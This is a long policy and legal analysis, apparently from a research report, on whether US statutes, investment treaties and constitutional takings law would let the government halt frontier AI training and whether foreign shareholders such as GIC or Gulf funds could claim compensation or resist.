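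The government can reply that access may eventually give away much of what is in a model's weights, because a foreign laboratory can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer could laboriously work out its source code. The government could also argue that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought this arguable and the overall legal framework at least plausible, but he doubted that it could justify blocking all foreign access if Anthropic's safeguards worked. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at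 the research group LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the restrictions a week later. Such challenges are difficult because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to contest agency decisions. A challenger has to show instead that officials went beyond the statute altogether or violated the Constitution.

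*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that the United States has shown both the legal power and the political will to decide which countries may use frontier models. The political will was plain, but the legal power is less certain because Anthropic obeyed before any court had examined the order.

#### What did the investors do?

Amazon, an American company, was the investor with the clearest role. It had put at least $13 billion into Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter came from that investment. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, nevertheless raised the alarm. It is unclear whether he expected export controls to follow. Amazon later stayed out of the negotiations.

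No foreign shareholder is known to have publicly objected to the June order or sued over it. One, SK Telecom, had already lost access to Mythos despite owning shares in Anthropic. South Korea's largest mobile operator invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023 and had recently gained access to Mythos through a programme for organisations that defend important software. Shortly before the June order, the White House told Anthropic to cut the company off because officials suspected it of ties to China, which SK Telecom denied. Anthropic did so immediately, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*.

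The June order depended on the nationality of users and employees, not of shareholders. Export rules count a company as foreign if it is not incorporated in the United States, so Anthropic counted as American despite its foreign shareholders. GIC counted as foreign, and Anthropic would have needed a licence before letting it use Fable.

#### How far does the example carry?

Anthropic stopped offering two models to customers, but it could still train new ones and kept selling others, including Claude Opus 4.8. An 18-day interruption probably cost it much less than a long halt to training would. The prospect of a settlement gave investors a reason to wait, and the company had good reason to avoid a fight with the government before its stock market listing.

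The order applied to one company, but a restraint commitment would have to cover every developer. The administration reportedly had no plans to treat other models with similar hacking abilities the same way.

The events of June show that the government can make a developer with foreign shareholders withdraw its best products within a day, at least when the company chooses to cooperate. The limits they revealed on that power were statutory.

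### When Anthropic went to court

A few months earlier, Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded permission for every lawful use. On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

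The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March and decided the case for Anthropic on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim". The statute before her, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. She held that it did not cover a company openly enforcing the limits in its contract. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out.

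The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, contrasting "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with interference in military procurement during a conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The statute covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation even if Anthropic meant well. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain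 risk* quotes her as writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk.

The California injunction stands, but the Defense Department can still remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in the department's work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was pending in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

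These rulings concern what the government buys, so they do not decide whether it could stop a company from developing AI. But they show that a court can intervene quickly, since Judge Lin blocked the government's measures 23 days after the formal designation. If she had instead blocked an order to halt training because it rested on a doubtful statute, Anthropic could have restarted the run while the United States remained bound by its promise to other countries.

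A wholly American-owned company could have made the same arguments as Anthropic about free speech and the wording of the statutes. Foreign control might even have helped the government in the California case, where the statute required an adversary. The appeals court's deference on national security suggests that an order to halt would have a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge if it had a clear statutory basis and a good factual record.

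### Which existing laws could stop a training run?

If the United States promised to pause the training of larger models, Congress passed no new law, and a developer in Texas refused to stop, the president would have to find authority to stop it in a law written for some other purpose.

| Existing power | Ordinary purpose | Could it stop the run in Texas? |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Controlling goods and technology that go to foreigners | Not directly |
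| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Sanctions and asset freezes | Doubtful |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Putting military orders first and allocating scarce supplies | Possibly, by diverting chips or other supplies |
| Supply-chain statutes | Excluding risky products from government systems | No |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Controlling communications in war or under threat of war | Untested |

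Export law comes closest to restricting training when it restricts a company's staff. Rozenshtein points out that Anthropic's weights fit the definition of controlled technology better than a chatbot's answers do. If Commerce required a licence before foreign employees could see the weights, researchers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents might have to leave the project. This could slow a developer badly, but its American staff could continue. Mayer Brown warns that a broad reading of the June letter could reach foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure.

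The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency. The threat must come largely from outside the United States, and a foreign country or person must have an interest in the property involved. A foreign shareholder might have such an interest. GIC's shares in Anthropic plainly qualify, but Anthropic's chips belong to the company, not its shareholders. Appeals courts have sometimes read "interest" broadly in cases about frozen assets, so the government could argue that a foreign shareholder has an interest in the chips too. It could not make that argument against a developer without foreign owners or creditors.

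An order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would still face serious obstacles. The act does not allow the president to restrict the exchange of "informational materials", such as books and films, and customers have argued that these include a model's output. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act did not authorise President Trump's tariffs, which suggests that the court would be wary of reading it to let a president suspend an industry. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* judged the act an even weaker basis for the June restrictions than export law.

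The Defense Production Act of 1950 looks broader, but a general halt under it would be hard to defend. Its first title lets the president make companies accept defence contracts ahead of others, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defence. He might divert a developer's next shipment of chips to the military, or try to claim time in its data centre. But Congress wrote the act to increase the supply of things the military needs, and it limits his control over civilian markets. In February, Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, which is the opposite of ordering a halt.

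The Defense Production Act could be more useful for checking compliance. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that relied on the act's information-gathering powers to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ computing operations. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a later president could issue a similar one if Congress renews the powers, as it must do periodically for most of the act.

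Section 706 of the Communications Act looks more like a power to order a shutdown. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war, he may close facilities for communication by wire. A data centre relies on such communication, but a training run is hard to describe as communication, and a president who had just agreed to a pause with China would struggle to justify proclaiming a threat of war.

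Without a statute, the president probably could not order a developer to stop. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Steel was essential to the war, so the court is unlikely to accept a weaker justification for closing AI laboratories. More recently, it has required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic importance, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

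Presidents can sometimes get developers to hold back by asking. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request, Spencer Fane reports, although Trump's executive order of 2 June by its own terms creates no mandatory licensing requirement. A company that fears export controls or the loss of federal contracts may agree to a pause. Another government would have little reason to rely on that agreement, because the company could change its mind and the next president might not ask for a pause.

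Rozenshtein proposes that Congress set up a process with real standards. A statute could cover anyone who trains a model above a given size in the United States, and any American company that does so elsewhere, without mentioning shareholders. Congress could also treat developers with foreign owners more strictly. The Atomic Energy Act, for example, bars companies under foreign ownership or control from holding commercial nuclear reactor licences, though in 2024 Congress relaxed the ban for investors from some allied countries.

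## Could foreign shareholders claim compensation if a treaty stopped their company?

A few foreign shareholders could file a claim against the United States, but they would probably lose. Singapore's GIC and Temasek, South Korea's chipmakers and the Oman Investment Authority come from countries whose trade agreements with the United States allow investor-state arbitration. SoftBank, the largest known foreign shareholder, and the state funds of Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia and Qatar appear to have no such right.

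### What the treaties promise

In an investment treaty, states promise to treat each other's investors fairly. A foreign shareholder with no right to arbitration has to use the local courts or ask its own government to take up the case, and *Barcelona Traction* left governments little scope to do that for shareholders. The United States made its promises to Singapore, Oman and South Korea in chapters of trade agreements that took effect in 2004, 2009 and 2012.

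The oldest promise is that a government may expropriate a foreigner's property only for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process, and on payment of its fair market value. In a direct expropriation, the government seizes the property or transfers the title, as when it nationalises a mine. In an indirect expropriation, the owner keeps the title but loses nearly all the benefit of owning the property, for instance because a regulator cancels the mine's only permit. A halt to AI training would raise a claim of indirect expropriation, because the investors would keep their shares.

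Fair and equitable treatment is a vaguer promise. The text of the Singapore agreement published by UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, defines it as the minimum treatment of foreigners that customary international law requires, including a fair hearing in court. Arbitrators have set that minimum low. In 2009 a tribunal rejected a claim by Glamis Gold, a Canadian company that California had required to refill its open-pit mines, because the state's conduct was not egregious enough. Many older treaties between other countries do not mention customary law, and tribunals have read those more generously to investors, sometimes protecting what they legitimately expected when they invested.

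The agreements also forbid a government from treating foreign investors worse than domestic ones in like circumstances. A training limit that applied to every developer above a certain size would easily meet that test, but one that applied only to developers with foreign shareholders would fail it.

### Which shareholders have a treaty?

| Investor | Investor state | Agreement with the United States | Can the investor start arbitration? |
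|---|---|---|---|
| GIC, Temasek | Singapore | Trade agreement, 2004 | Yes |
| Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom | South Korea | Trade agreement, 2012 | Yes |
| Oman Investment Authority | Oman | Trade agreement, 2009 | Yes |
| SoftBank | Japan | Friendship treaty, 1953 | No, only Japan could sue |
| MGX, Mubadala | United Arab Emirates | None with arbitration | No |
| Public Investment Fund, Humain | Saudi Arabia | None with arbitration | No |
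| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | None with arbitration | No |
| TSMC | Taiwan | None with arbitration | No |

State ownership does not disqualify GIC. *Singapore* (2003), the World Trade Institute's copy of the agreement, defines investments to include shares, and investors to include the state itself and any enterprise, "whether privately or governmentally owned". The competition chapter names Temasek and describes companies that invest Singapore's reserves, so the negotiators had these funds in mind, but the investment chapter does not exclude them.

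The South Korean chipmakers could claim for their shares but probably not for lost orders, which may be worth more to them. Under the text in the International Trade Administration's *Investment* (2023), a claim to payment that arises only from selling goods is not an investment, and neither are expected profits by themselves. A long-term supply contract might still give Samsung an argument, since an exchange of letters published by the International Trade Administration (2007) confirms that contract rights in an investment count as property.

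Japan's 1953 treaty with the United States, which Sumitomo's American subsidiary failed to use as a defense in 1982, requires compensation when the United States takes a Japanese company's property. SoftBank cannot enforce the treaty itself. The Japanese government would have to sue the United States, its most important military ally, at the International Court of Justice over one company's investments.

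Some smaller investors have rights that Abu Dhabi lacks. The United States has an investment treaty with Estonia from the 1990s, so Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, could perhaps file a claim if he still owns shares. South Korean savers with a few Anthropic shares might also be able to. Few of them would spend millions of dollars on lawyers on their own, but tribunals have accepted mass claims, including one by some 60,000 Italians who held Argentine bonds.

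#### Cover through a holding company

An Emirati fund could try to obtain treaty rights by owning its shares through a company in Singapore. The agreements treat a company as Singaporean or South Korean if it is organised under that country's law, even if foreigners own it.

They also let the United States refuse protection to a shell company. If outsiders own or control the company and it has no substantial business activities in Singapore, its claim can fail. A company with only a nameplate and a registered agent there would not pass that test, but a subsidiary with offices, staff and an investment business might. The Netherlands and Luxembourg, the favourite locations for this kind of planning, are little help because they have no arbitration treaty with the United States.

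A claim could also fail if shareholders sought treaty protection too late. In April 2010 the Australian government announced that cigarettes would have to be sold in plain packets. In February 2011 Philip Morris, the American tobacco company, moved its Australian business under its Hong Kong subsidiary, which later that year brought a claim under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. In December 2015 the tribunal dismissed the claim without ruling on the packaging law. It found that Philip Morris had abused its rights by reorganising mainly to gain treaty protection when the dispute was already foreseeable. Australia still had to pay about half its legal costs.

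MGX would therefore have to move its shares before it could foresee a dispute over a restriction. Politicians are already proposing AI limits, but no American government has announced one, so a fund that reorganised now would be in a better position than Philip Morris was. If a president announced a treaty on training limits, it would probably be too late to reorganise.

### What GIC could claim

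Suppose the United States agreed with other countries to cap training runs, Congress passed the necessary law, and the value of Anthropic fell by half. GIC reportedly owns about 1%. At the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, its loss would be:

1% × $965 billion = $9.65 billion

50% × $9.65 billion = $4.825 billion

GIC would have to give at least 90 days' notice before filing, wait until six months after the events, and file within three years of learning of the breach and the loss. It would also have to give up the right to sue for damages over the same measure in any court. Three arbitrators would decide the case, normally one chosen by GIC, one by the United States and one by agreement between them.

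The United States would first dispute that GIC could claim. When shares fall because the company has lost business, lawyers call the shareholder's loss reflective loss, and most national legal systems let only the company recover it. Investment tribunals have usually been more willing to let shareholders claim. CMS, an American energy company, owned about 29% of an Argentine gas pipeline operator when Argentina stopped linking gas tariffs to the dollar. A tribunal let CMS claim as a minority shareholder and awarded it $133 million in 2005. In 2004 another tribunal accepted that GAMI, an American company with 14% of a Mexican sugar group, could bring a claim against Mexico, though GAMI lost on the merits.

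The Singapore agreement's wording gives the United States a better argument than Argentina had. An investor may claim on its own behalf for its own loss, or on behalf of a company that it owns or controls. GIC does not control Anthropic. Washington has long maintained that separating these two routes prevents minority shareholders from recovering for reflective loss and limits them to injuries to their own rights, such as a denied vote or dividend. In 2020 a tribunal majority rejected that reading of similar wording in a case against Guatemala. Awards do not bind later tribunals, so other arbitrators could decide differently.

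If GIC got past this objection, it would have to show that losing half the value of its stake amounted to expropriation. *The Evolution of Indirect Expropriation Clauses* (2016) collects court and tribunal decisions, and in many of these cases arbitrators refused compensation when a measure had not destroyed all or almost all of an investment's value. GIC would still own its shares, could vote and sell them, and might collect dividends from Anthropic's existing models. It has reportedly invested just over $4.5 billion in the company, so even at half its value the stake would be worth roughly what GIC paid.

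The size of the loss would be hard to prove too. AI shares might have been falling anyway, and GIC could claim only for the loss the restriction caused. An agreement that also bound all of its rivals might cost Anthropic less than a halt it faced alone, because it could keep selling its current models without paying to develop new ones. Still, GIC's stake was worth $15 billion at the November offer price, so a fall by half from that price would have cost it $7.5 billion.

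### The public welfare defence

Under an annex to the United States' agreement with South Korea, non-discriminatory regulation designed and applied to protect public welfare, including health and safety, is not an indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances". One example is an action that is extremely severe or disproportionate in light of its purpose or effect. Singapore and the United States agreed a similar rule in letters of May 2003, which form part of their agreement.

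A law that capped training for every developer to prevent catastrophic accidents would fit that rule well. GIC's best reply would be that completely stopping a leading developer is one of the rare circumstances. GIC would have a stronger case against an order that singled out one company, as the June order on Fable 5 did, particularly if the evidence of danger was weak. The government could more easily defend a cap that left existing products on sale.

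The best-known award against an investor in such a case concerned Methanex, a Canadian company that made methanol, an ingredient of the petrol additive MTBE. California banned MTBE because it was leaking into drinking water, and Methanex claimed about $970 million from the United States under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). In August 2005 the tribunal dismissed the claim and ordered Methanex to pay about $4 million in costs. It held that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not expropriation unless the government had made the investor a specific commitment not to regulate.

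GIC could invoke that exception if an American official had promised it in writing, as a condition of its investment, that Washington would never limit AI training. General speeches welcoming foreign investment in AI would probably not be specific enough.

Methanex also lost because the agreement covered only measures "relating to" the investor or its investment, which the tribunal read as requiring a legally significant connection. The ban concerned MTBE, but Methanex sold methanol. The Singapore agreement uses the same words, so the United States could argue that a cap on training relates to Anthropic and not to its shareholders. This argument is weaker than it was against Methanex, because GIC's shares are themselves an investment under the agreement and GIC owns part of the company subject to the cap.

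Uruguay defeated a claim by Philip Morris even though the treaty had no public welfare clause. The company's Swiss businesses brought the claim in 2010 under the treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80% of a cigarette packet and had allowed each brand only one version, which ended the sale of several varieties. In July 2016 the tribunal rejected every claim, finding that the business had kept enough of its value and that both rules were a valid use of the state's power to protect public health. One of the three arbitrators, Gary Born, dissented on the one-version rule, which he considered arbitrary. Philip Morris had asked for about $22 million and had to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs.

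The public welfare clause does not apply to fair and equitable treatment, so GIC could claim a breach of that standard as well as expropriation. It would probably lose the fair treatment claim if Congress had legislated, an agency had heard the companies and the rules applied to everyone. An order with 90 minutes' notice, no published reasons and no hearing would be easier to challenge, though a tribunal might still find that it was not egregious enough to violate customary law.

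### The security exception

The United States could invoke a national security exception before the arbitrators reached any of those questions. Its trade agreements let it take measures that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests or to meet its obligations on international peace and security. The United States has argued for decades that this wording leaves that judgment to the government taking the measure.

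A footnote in the American agreement with South Korea requires a tribunal to find that the security exception applies if a government invokes it. In 2024 a tribunal applied the same wording in the American agreement with Colombia and dismissed a claim by American investors in a luxury property development that Colombian prosecutors had seized. Samsung would therefore have little chance of winning compensation if the United States declared a training limit necessary for its security.

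The Singapore agreement has no such footnote in the copy kept by the Organization of American States (OAS, *United States*). GIC could ask a tribunal to check at least whether the government had invoked security in good faith. A World Trade Organization panel did roughly that in 2019, when Russia relied on a similar clause to restrict Ukrainian goods, and found that Russia had met the test. A government that had just signed an agreement to prevent dangerous AI could easily show good faith, but a president who used the exception to punish a company for criticising him might not find it so easy.

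Argentina's treaty with the United States allowed measures "necessary" for essential security but did not include the words "it considers", so arbitrators decided for themselves whether Argentina's emergency measures in the 2001 financial crisis had been necessary. The CMS tribunal decided they had not been. In 2006, another tribunal excused Argentina for about 17 months of the same crisis, in a claim by LG&E, an American energy company with similar gas investments.

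### Would a new AI treaty override the old one?

A treaty between the United States and China would not change US obligations to Singapore. Under the Vienna Convention, two states remain bound by their agreement even if one later makes a conflicting agreement with a third. If GIC brought a claim, the United States therefore could not defend itself by arguing that the treaty with China had cancelled those obligations.

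If Singapore joined the AI treaty, that treaty would prevail over the earlier treaty protecting its investors wherever the two were incompatible. They would probably be compatible, though, because the United States could limit training and still pay compensation. In 2000, a tribunal ruled on a similar question after Costa Rica expropriated a coastal estate to protect wildlife. It held that even when a state expropriates property for an environmental purpose and under an international obligation, "the state's obligation to pay compensation remains". Costa Rica had taken the land, not just restricted its use, so the case does not decide whether a limit on training would count as expropriation.

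An AI treaty could still help the United States as evidence. If dozens of countries, including Singapore, had agreed that very large training runs endangered the public, GIC could hardly argue that the American cap was arbitrary. The parties could also write a clause into the treaty excluding compensation claims.

The United States and Singapore could also settle the matter through a joint committee, which can adopt interpretations of their trade agreement that bind tribunals. The committee could declare that a general training limit is not an expropriation. The three NAFTA governments used a similar power in 2001 to narrow the guarantee of fair and equitable treatment while the Methanex case was pending. Singapore would have to agree to weaken its own fund's claim, which it might do in return for something else. Failing that, either government can end the trade agreement with six months'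 notice. The agreement's closing article does not extend protection for existing investments by ten years or more, as many standalone investment treaties do, but the United States would lose a useful trade deal to avoid one lawsuit.

### What a tribunal can order

A tribunal under the Singapore agreement may award money, interest and costs. It can also order the government to return property, though the government may pay instead. The tribunal may not impose punitive damages or order the government to suspend the measure while the case is running. Even if GIC won, Anthropic would still have to stay under the cap.

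A dispute between governments works differently. Under the South Korean agreement, a state that loses such a case would generally be expected to remove the offending measure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the U.S.-South Korea Free Trade Agreement (KORUS FTA)*. If it does not, it can pay compensation or accept retaliation such as higher tariffs. The Korean government could therefore put more direct pressure on the United States to lift a cap than Samsung could, but it would face the same security exception, and a ruling against the United States would not invalidate the cap under American law.

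Investment treaties do little to stop a state from restraining a company, but they can leave it owing compensation. The United States could keep its promise to China and still lose a claim by GIC over the same action. However, GIC's entire claimed loss would be about $4.8 billion, which is 1% of the $482.5 billion that Anthropic would lose if its value fell by half.

### The company's own claim under the Constitution

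Anthropic could bring a far larger claim under the US Constitution, whether or not it had foreign shareholders. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If a cap on training counted as a taking, the company could in principle claim its full loss.

The main test for a regulation that leaves the owner in possession comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Penn Central wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys on top of Grand Central Terminal, and the city refused because the station was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court ruled for the city by six votes to three. It considered the economic impact on the owner, how far the rule interfered with the distinct expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action.

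Those factors appear almost word for word in the annex to the South Korean agreement. In 2002 Congress had instructed American negotiators not to give foreign investors greater substantive rights than American investors have at home, and the drafters borrowed from domestic law. An arbitration tribunal would therefore apply much the same test to GIC as a court would apply to Anthropic.

Applied to a training cap, the *Penn Central* factors mostly favour the government:

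- **Economic impact.** A loss of half would be enormous in dollars but may be too small in proportion. In 2011 the federal appeals court that hears these cases noted that it knew of no taking where value had fallen by less than half.
- **Expectations.** Anthropic has publicly asked for regulation and warned investors about the risks of its own technology, so it could not easily claim to have relied on permanent freedom to train.
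- **Character of the action.** A general safety rule looks better than an order against one company, and much better than a physical seizure.

The closest historical case is also discouraging for developers. In 1942 the US government ordered gold mines to close unless they were essential to the war, hoping the miners would move to copper and other metals. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the order was not a taking because the government had not occupied the mines or used them itself. In 1992 the court added that owners of personal property, unlike landowners, should expect that a new regulation might make it worthless.

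Physical seizure would change the answer. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers when it required them to hand over part of their crop. If a restraint agreement obliged the United States to confiscate chips, it would owe compensation to the owners, whatever their nationality. An agreement that required chips to sit idle under seal would be a harder case.

The Constitution also gives foreign investors some protection. In 1931 the Supreme Court allowed a Russian company to claim compensation for ships the United States had requisitioned. But a shareholder normally cannot sue for the company's loss, so GIC would benefit from a successful claim by Anthropic only through the value of its stock. If GIC won its own arbitration and Anthropic also won in court, the government might have to argue that it was paying twice for the same loss.

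### Does the fear of claims deter governments?

Critics of investment treaties argue that the threat of a claim can deter a state from regulating, whether or not the claim would succeed. They call this regulatory chill. A ministry that expects a lawsuit for several billion dollars, years of legal fees and an unpredictable panel of arbitrators may weaken a rule or never propose it. If the critics are right, a state might promise less restraint because its developers have foreign owners, even if those owners would lose every case.

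Canada's ban on the fuel additive MMT is the usual example. In 1997 Parliament banned importing MMT or trading it between provinces, and Ethyl, its American manufacturer, brought a NAFTA claim for about $250 million. The next year Canada withdrew the ban and paid Ethyl about $13 million. But a Canadian panel had just found that the ban broke an agreement on trade between the provinces, so Canada might have withdrawn it even without Ethyl's claim.

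The tobacco cases gave clearer signs that the threat of claims can delay a law. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would require plain cigarette packets but would wait for the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's law. Its parliament passed the law in September 2016, nine months after Philip Morris lost its case against Australia. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott, two Canadian law professors, interviewed officials in Ontario and found that ministries had begun to check environmental proposals for trade and investment risks before adopting them. Such checks can improve a rule as well as weaken it, and there is no way to count the rules that officials decided not to draft.

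The evidence from the United States points the other way. California kept its plan to ban MTBE while Methanex's claim was pending, though it postponed the ban by a year because it feared petrol shortages. TransCanada, a Canadian pipeline company, claimed $15 billion after President Obama rejected its Keystone XL pipeline. It dropped the claim when President Trump approved the project in 2017. President Biden revoked the permit on his first day in office, even though the company had already sued once. It sued again, and in 2024 a tribunal dismissed the case because NAFTA had ended before the revocation.

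By the end of 2025, no investor had won an award against the United States. Singaporean investors do not seem eager to bring claims. The Singapore Institute of Directors found that the Trump administration's tariffs had led to no formal claim under the Singapore agreement, though it thought one was possible.

For a training cap, the extra deterrent from foreign shareholders looks small. A president prepared to remove almost half a trillion dollars from one company's value, most of it belonging to Americans, would be unlikely to change course over a further $4.8 billion that the government would probably never have to pay. The domestic constitutional claim is a hundred times larger and would exist without GIC's investment. The deterrent is stronger for smaller home states with older treaties. France's investment treaty with the United Arab Emirates, for example, dates from 1991, before governments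 began writing American-style public welfare clauses, and an award of a few billion euros would take up a larger share of France's budget.

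## Can foreign owners use money, computing capacity or diplomacy to change a commitment?

A foreign shareholder has almost no say in how a developer is run and only a weak claim to compensation, but it has other ways to resist a halt. It can stop funding the developer, offer it a place to operate elsewhere, ask its own government to bargain with the home state, or lobby. Bargaining between governments is the most likely of these to change what a state promises, though it would work almost as well if the investor state owned no shares.

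### Refusing new capital

Frontier developers spend enormous sums on chips and data centres, so an investor could threaten to withhold further funding unless the company kept training. The threat might work against a voluntary pause, which a company can end whenever it likes. It makes little sense against a legal order, because a developer cannot break the law to please an investor, and a company barred from training a larger model needs less new money.

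Anthropic could also manage without any single investor. By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion in its lifetime and still had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to thezvi. It then received about $79.4 billion from its public offering, as Hindustan Times reports, and $26 billion from the technology companies that bought non-voting shares:

$131.7 billion + $79.4 billion + $26 billion = $237.1 billion

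This leaves out whatever Anthropic earned or spent after June. GIC's reported $4.5 billion equals about 2% of the total.

Anthropic's existing bills would be a bigger problem in a halt. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, counted about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. The total includes $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so $237 billion would cover roughly four to five years of payments even if Anthropic sold nothing. It would probably still sell a lot, because a ban on training new models need not stop it from selling existing ones. At the third quarter's rate of $16.8 billion, revenue would be about $67 billion a year.

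On thezvi's estimate of about $800 billion in computing commitments, Anthropic's cash would last only two to three years without revenue. A long halt could therefore lead Anthropic to seek more money from its investors or easier terms from its suppliers. Google and Amazon, the two suppliers with the most to forgive, are also its largest outside shareholders, and both are American.

Anthropic also has many other potential investors. It set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for small investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). Brad Gerstner, whose American firm Altimeter was already a shareholder, wanted to invest another $5 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic $1.4 trillion IPO*. The shares opened 34% above the offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*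 (2026). Investors would be less eager to buy shares in a company that could not train its next model, but this would apply to American investors as well as foreign ones.

OpenAI is more exposed, because it is still private and its latest share sale has raised less than it hoped. SoftBank had leverage over OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 while it still owed most of its promised investment. It was due to finish paying by October 2026, so it has less leverage now unless OpenAI wants more money. If SoftBank and the Gulf funds refused to invest more, OpenAI would probably have to build more slowly, which an investor who objected to a halt would not want.

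#### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

The best evidence that investors' money can influence an executive is Dario Amodei's leaked July 2025 memo about raising money in the Gulf. He accepted that raising it there would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. The American Bazaar quotes him as saying "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are".

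He argued that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He distinguished selling Gulf investors a purely financial stake from building large training centres in the region, which he still opposed because authoritarian governments could use control over AI's supply chain to gain military power or leverage over democracies.

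Kurko's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (2025) described the plan as an ethical reversal. Amodei had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, as The Decoder points out. Less than two months after the memo, Anthropic named Qatar's fund as a "significant" investor, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025).

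Amodei's argument that Anthropic needed Gulf money was stronger in 2025 than it is now. In November 2026 Anthropic raised about $105 billion within days, roughly what he had thought the whole Gulf could supply. Gulf money helped it get that far, but Anthropic no longer depends on it. His worry about the "soft power" of investors who might fund later rounds applies more to a developer that is still raising money privately, such as OpenAI.

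### Moving the work to the Gulf

G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that shares a chairman with MGX, is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre cluster. It is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The Middle East now has about one gigawatt of data centre capacity in total. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners in the project, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026).

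If Congress banned training runs above a certain size and OpenAI tried to carry one out in Abu Dhabi, the company would need several things that different people control.

| What the run needs | Who controls it | What the United States could do |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and electricity | G42 and the Emirati authorities | Ask the Emirates to refuse |
| Chips | Whoever bought them: G42, its cloud division Core42, or an American company | Stop further deliveries and restrict resale |
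| Model weights and training code | OpenAI | Forbid OpenAI to send or use them |
| Engineers | OpenAI | Penalise the company and any Americans who take part |
| Permission to import chips | US Commerce Department | Refuse it or let it lapse |

The United States has most control over the weights and the engineers, because the weights belong to an American company and the engineers work for it. A ban that covered American developers wherever they trained would make it illegal to move training to Abu Dhabi, even without Abu Dhabi's help, and the US government could punish OpenAI at home.

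#### What the export rules allow

The Commerce Department issued new conditions for exporting chips to the Emirates on 10 July 2026. They appear in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The most advanced AI chips still need a licence, except when the buyer and every end user is on an approved list. That list has three parts:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies
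- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

MGX is not on the list, but the department says it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving the fund. Approval does not override separate American restrictions on dangerous uses and users. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) cautions that the rule widens exceptions to licensing but does not abolish the licensing requirement.

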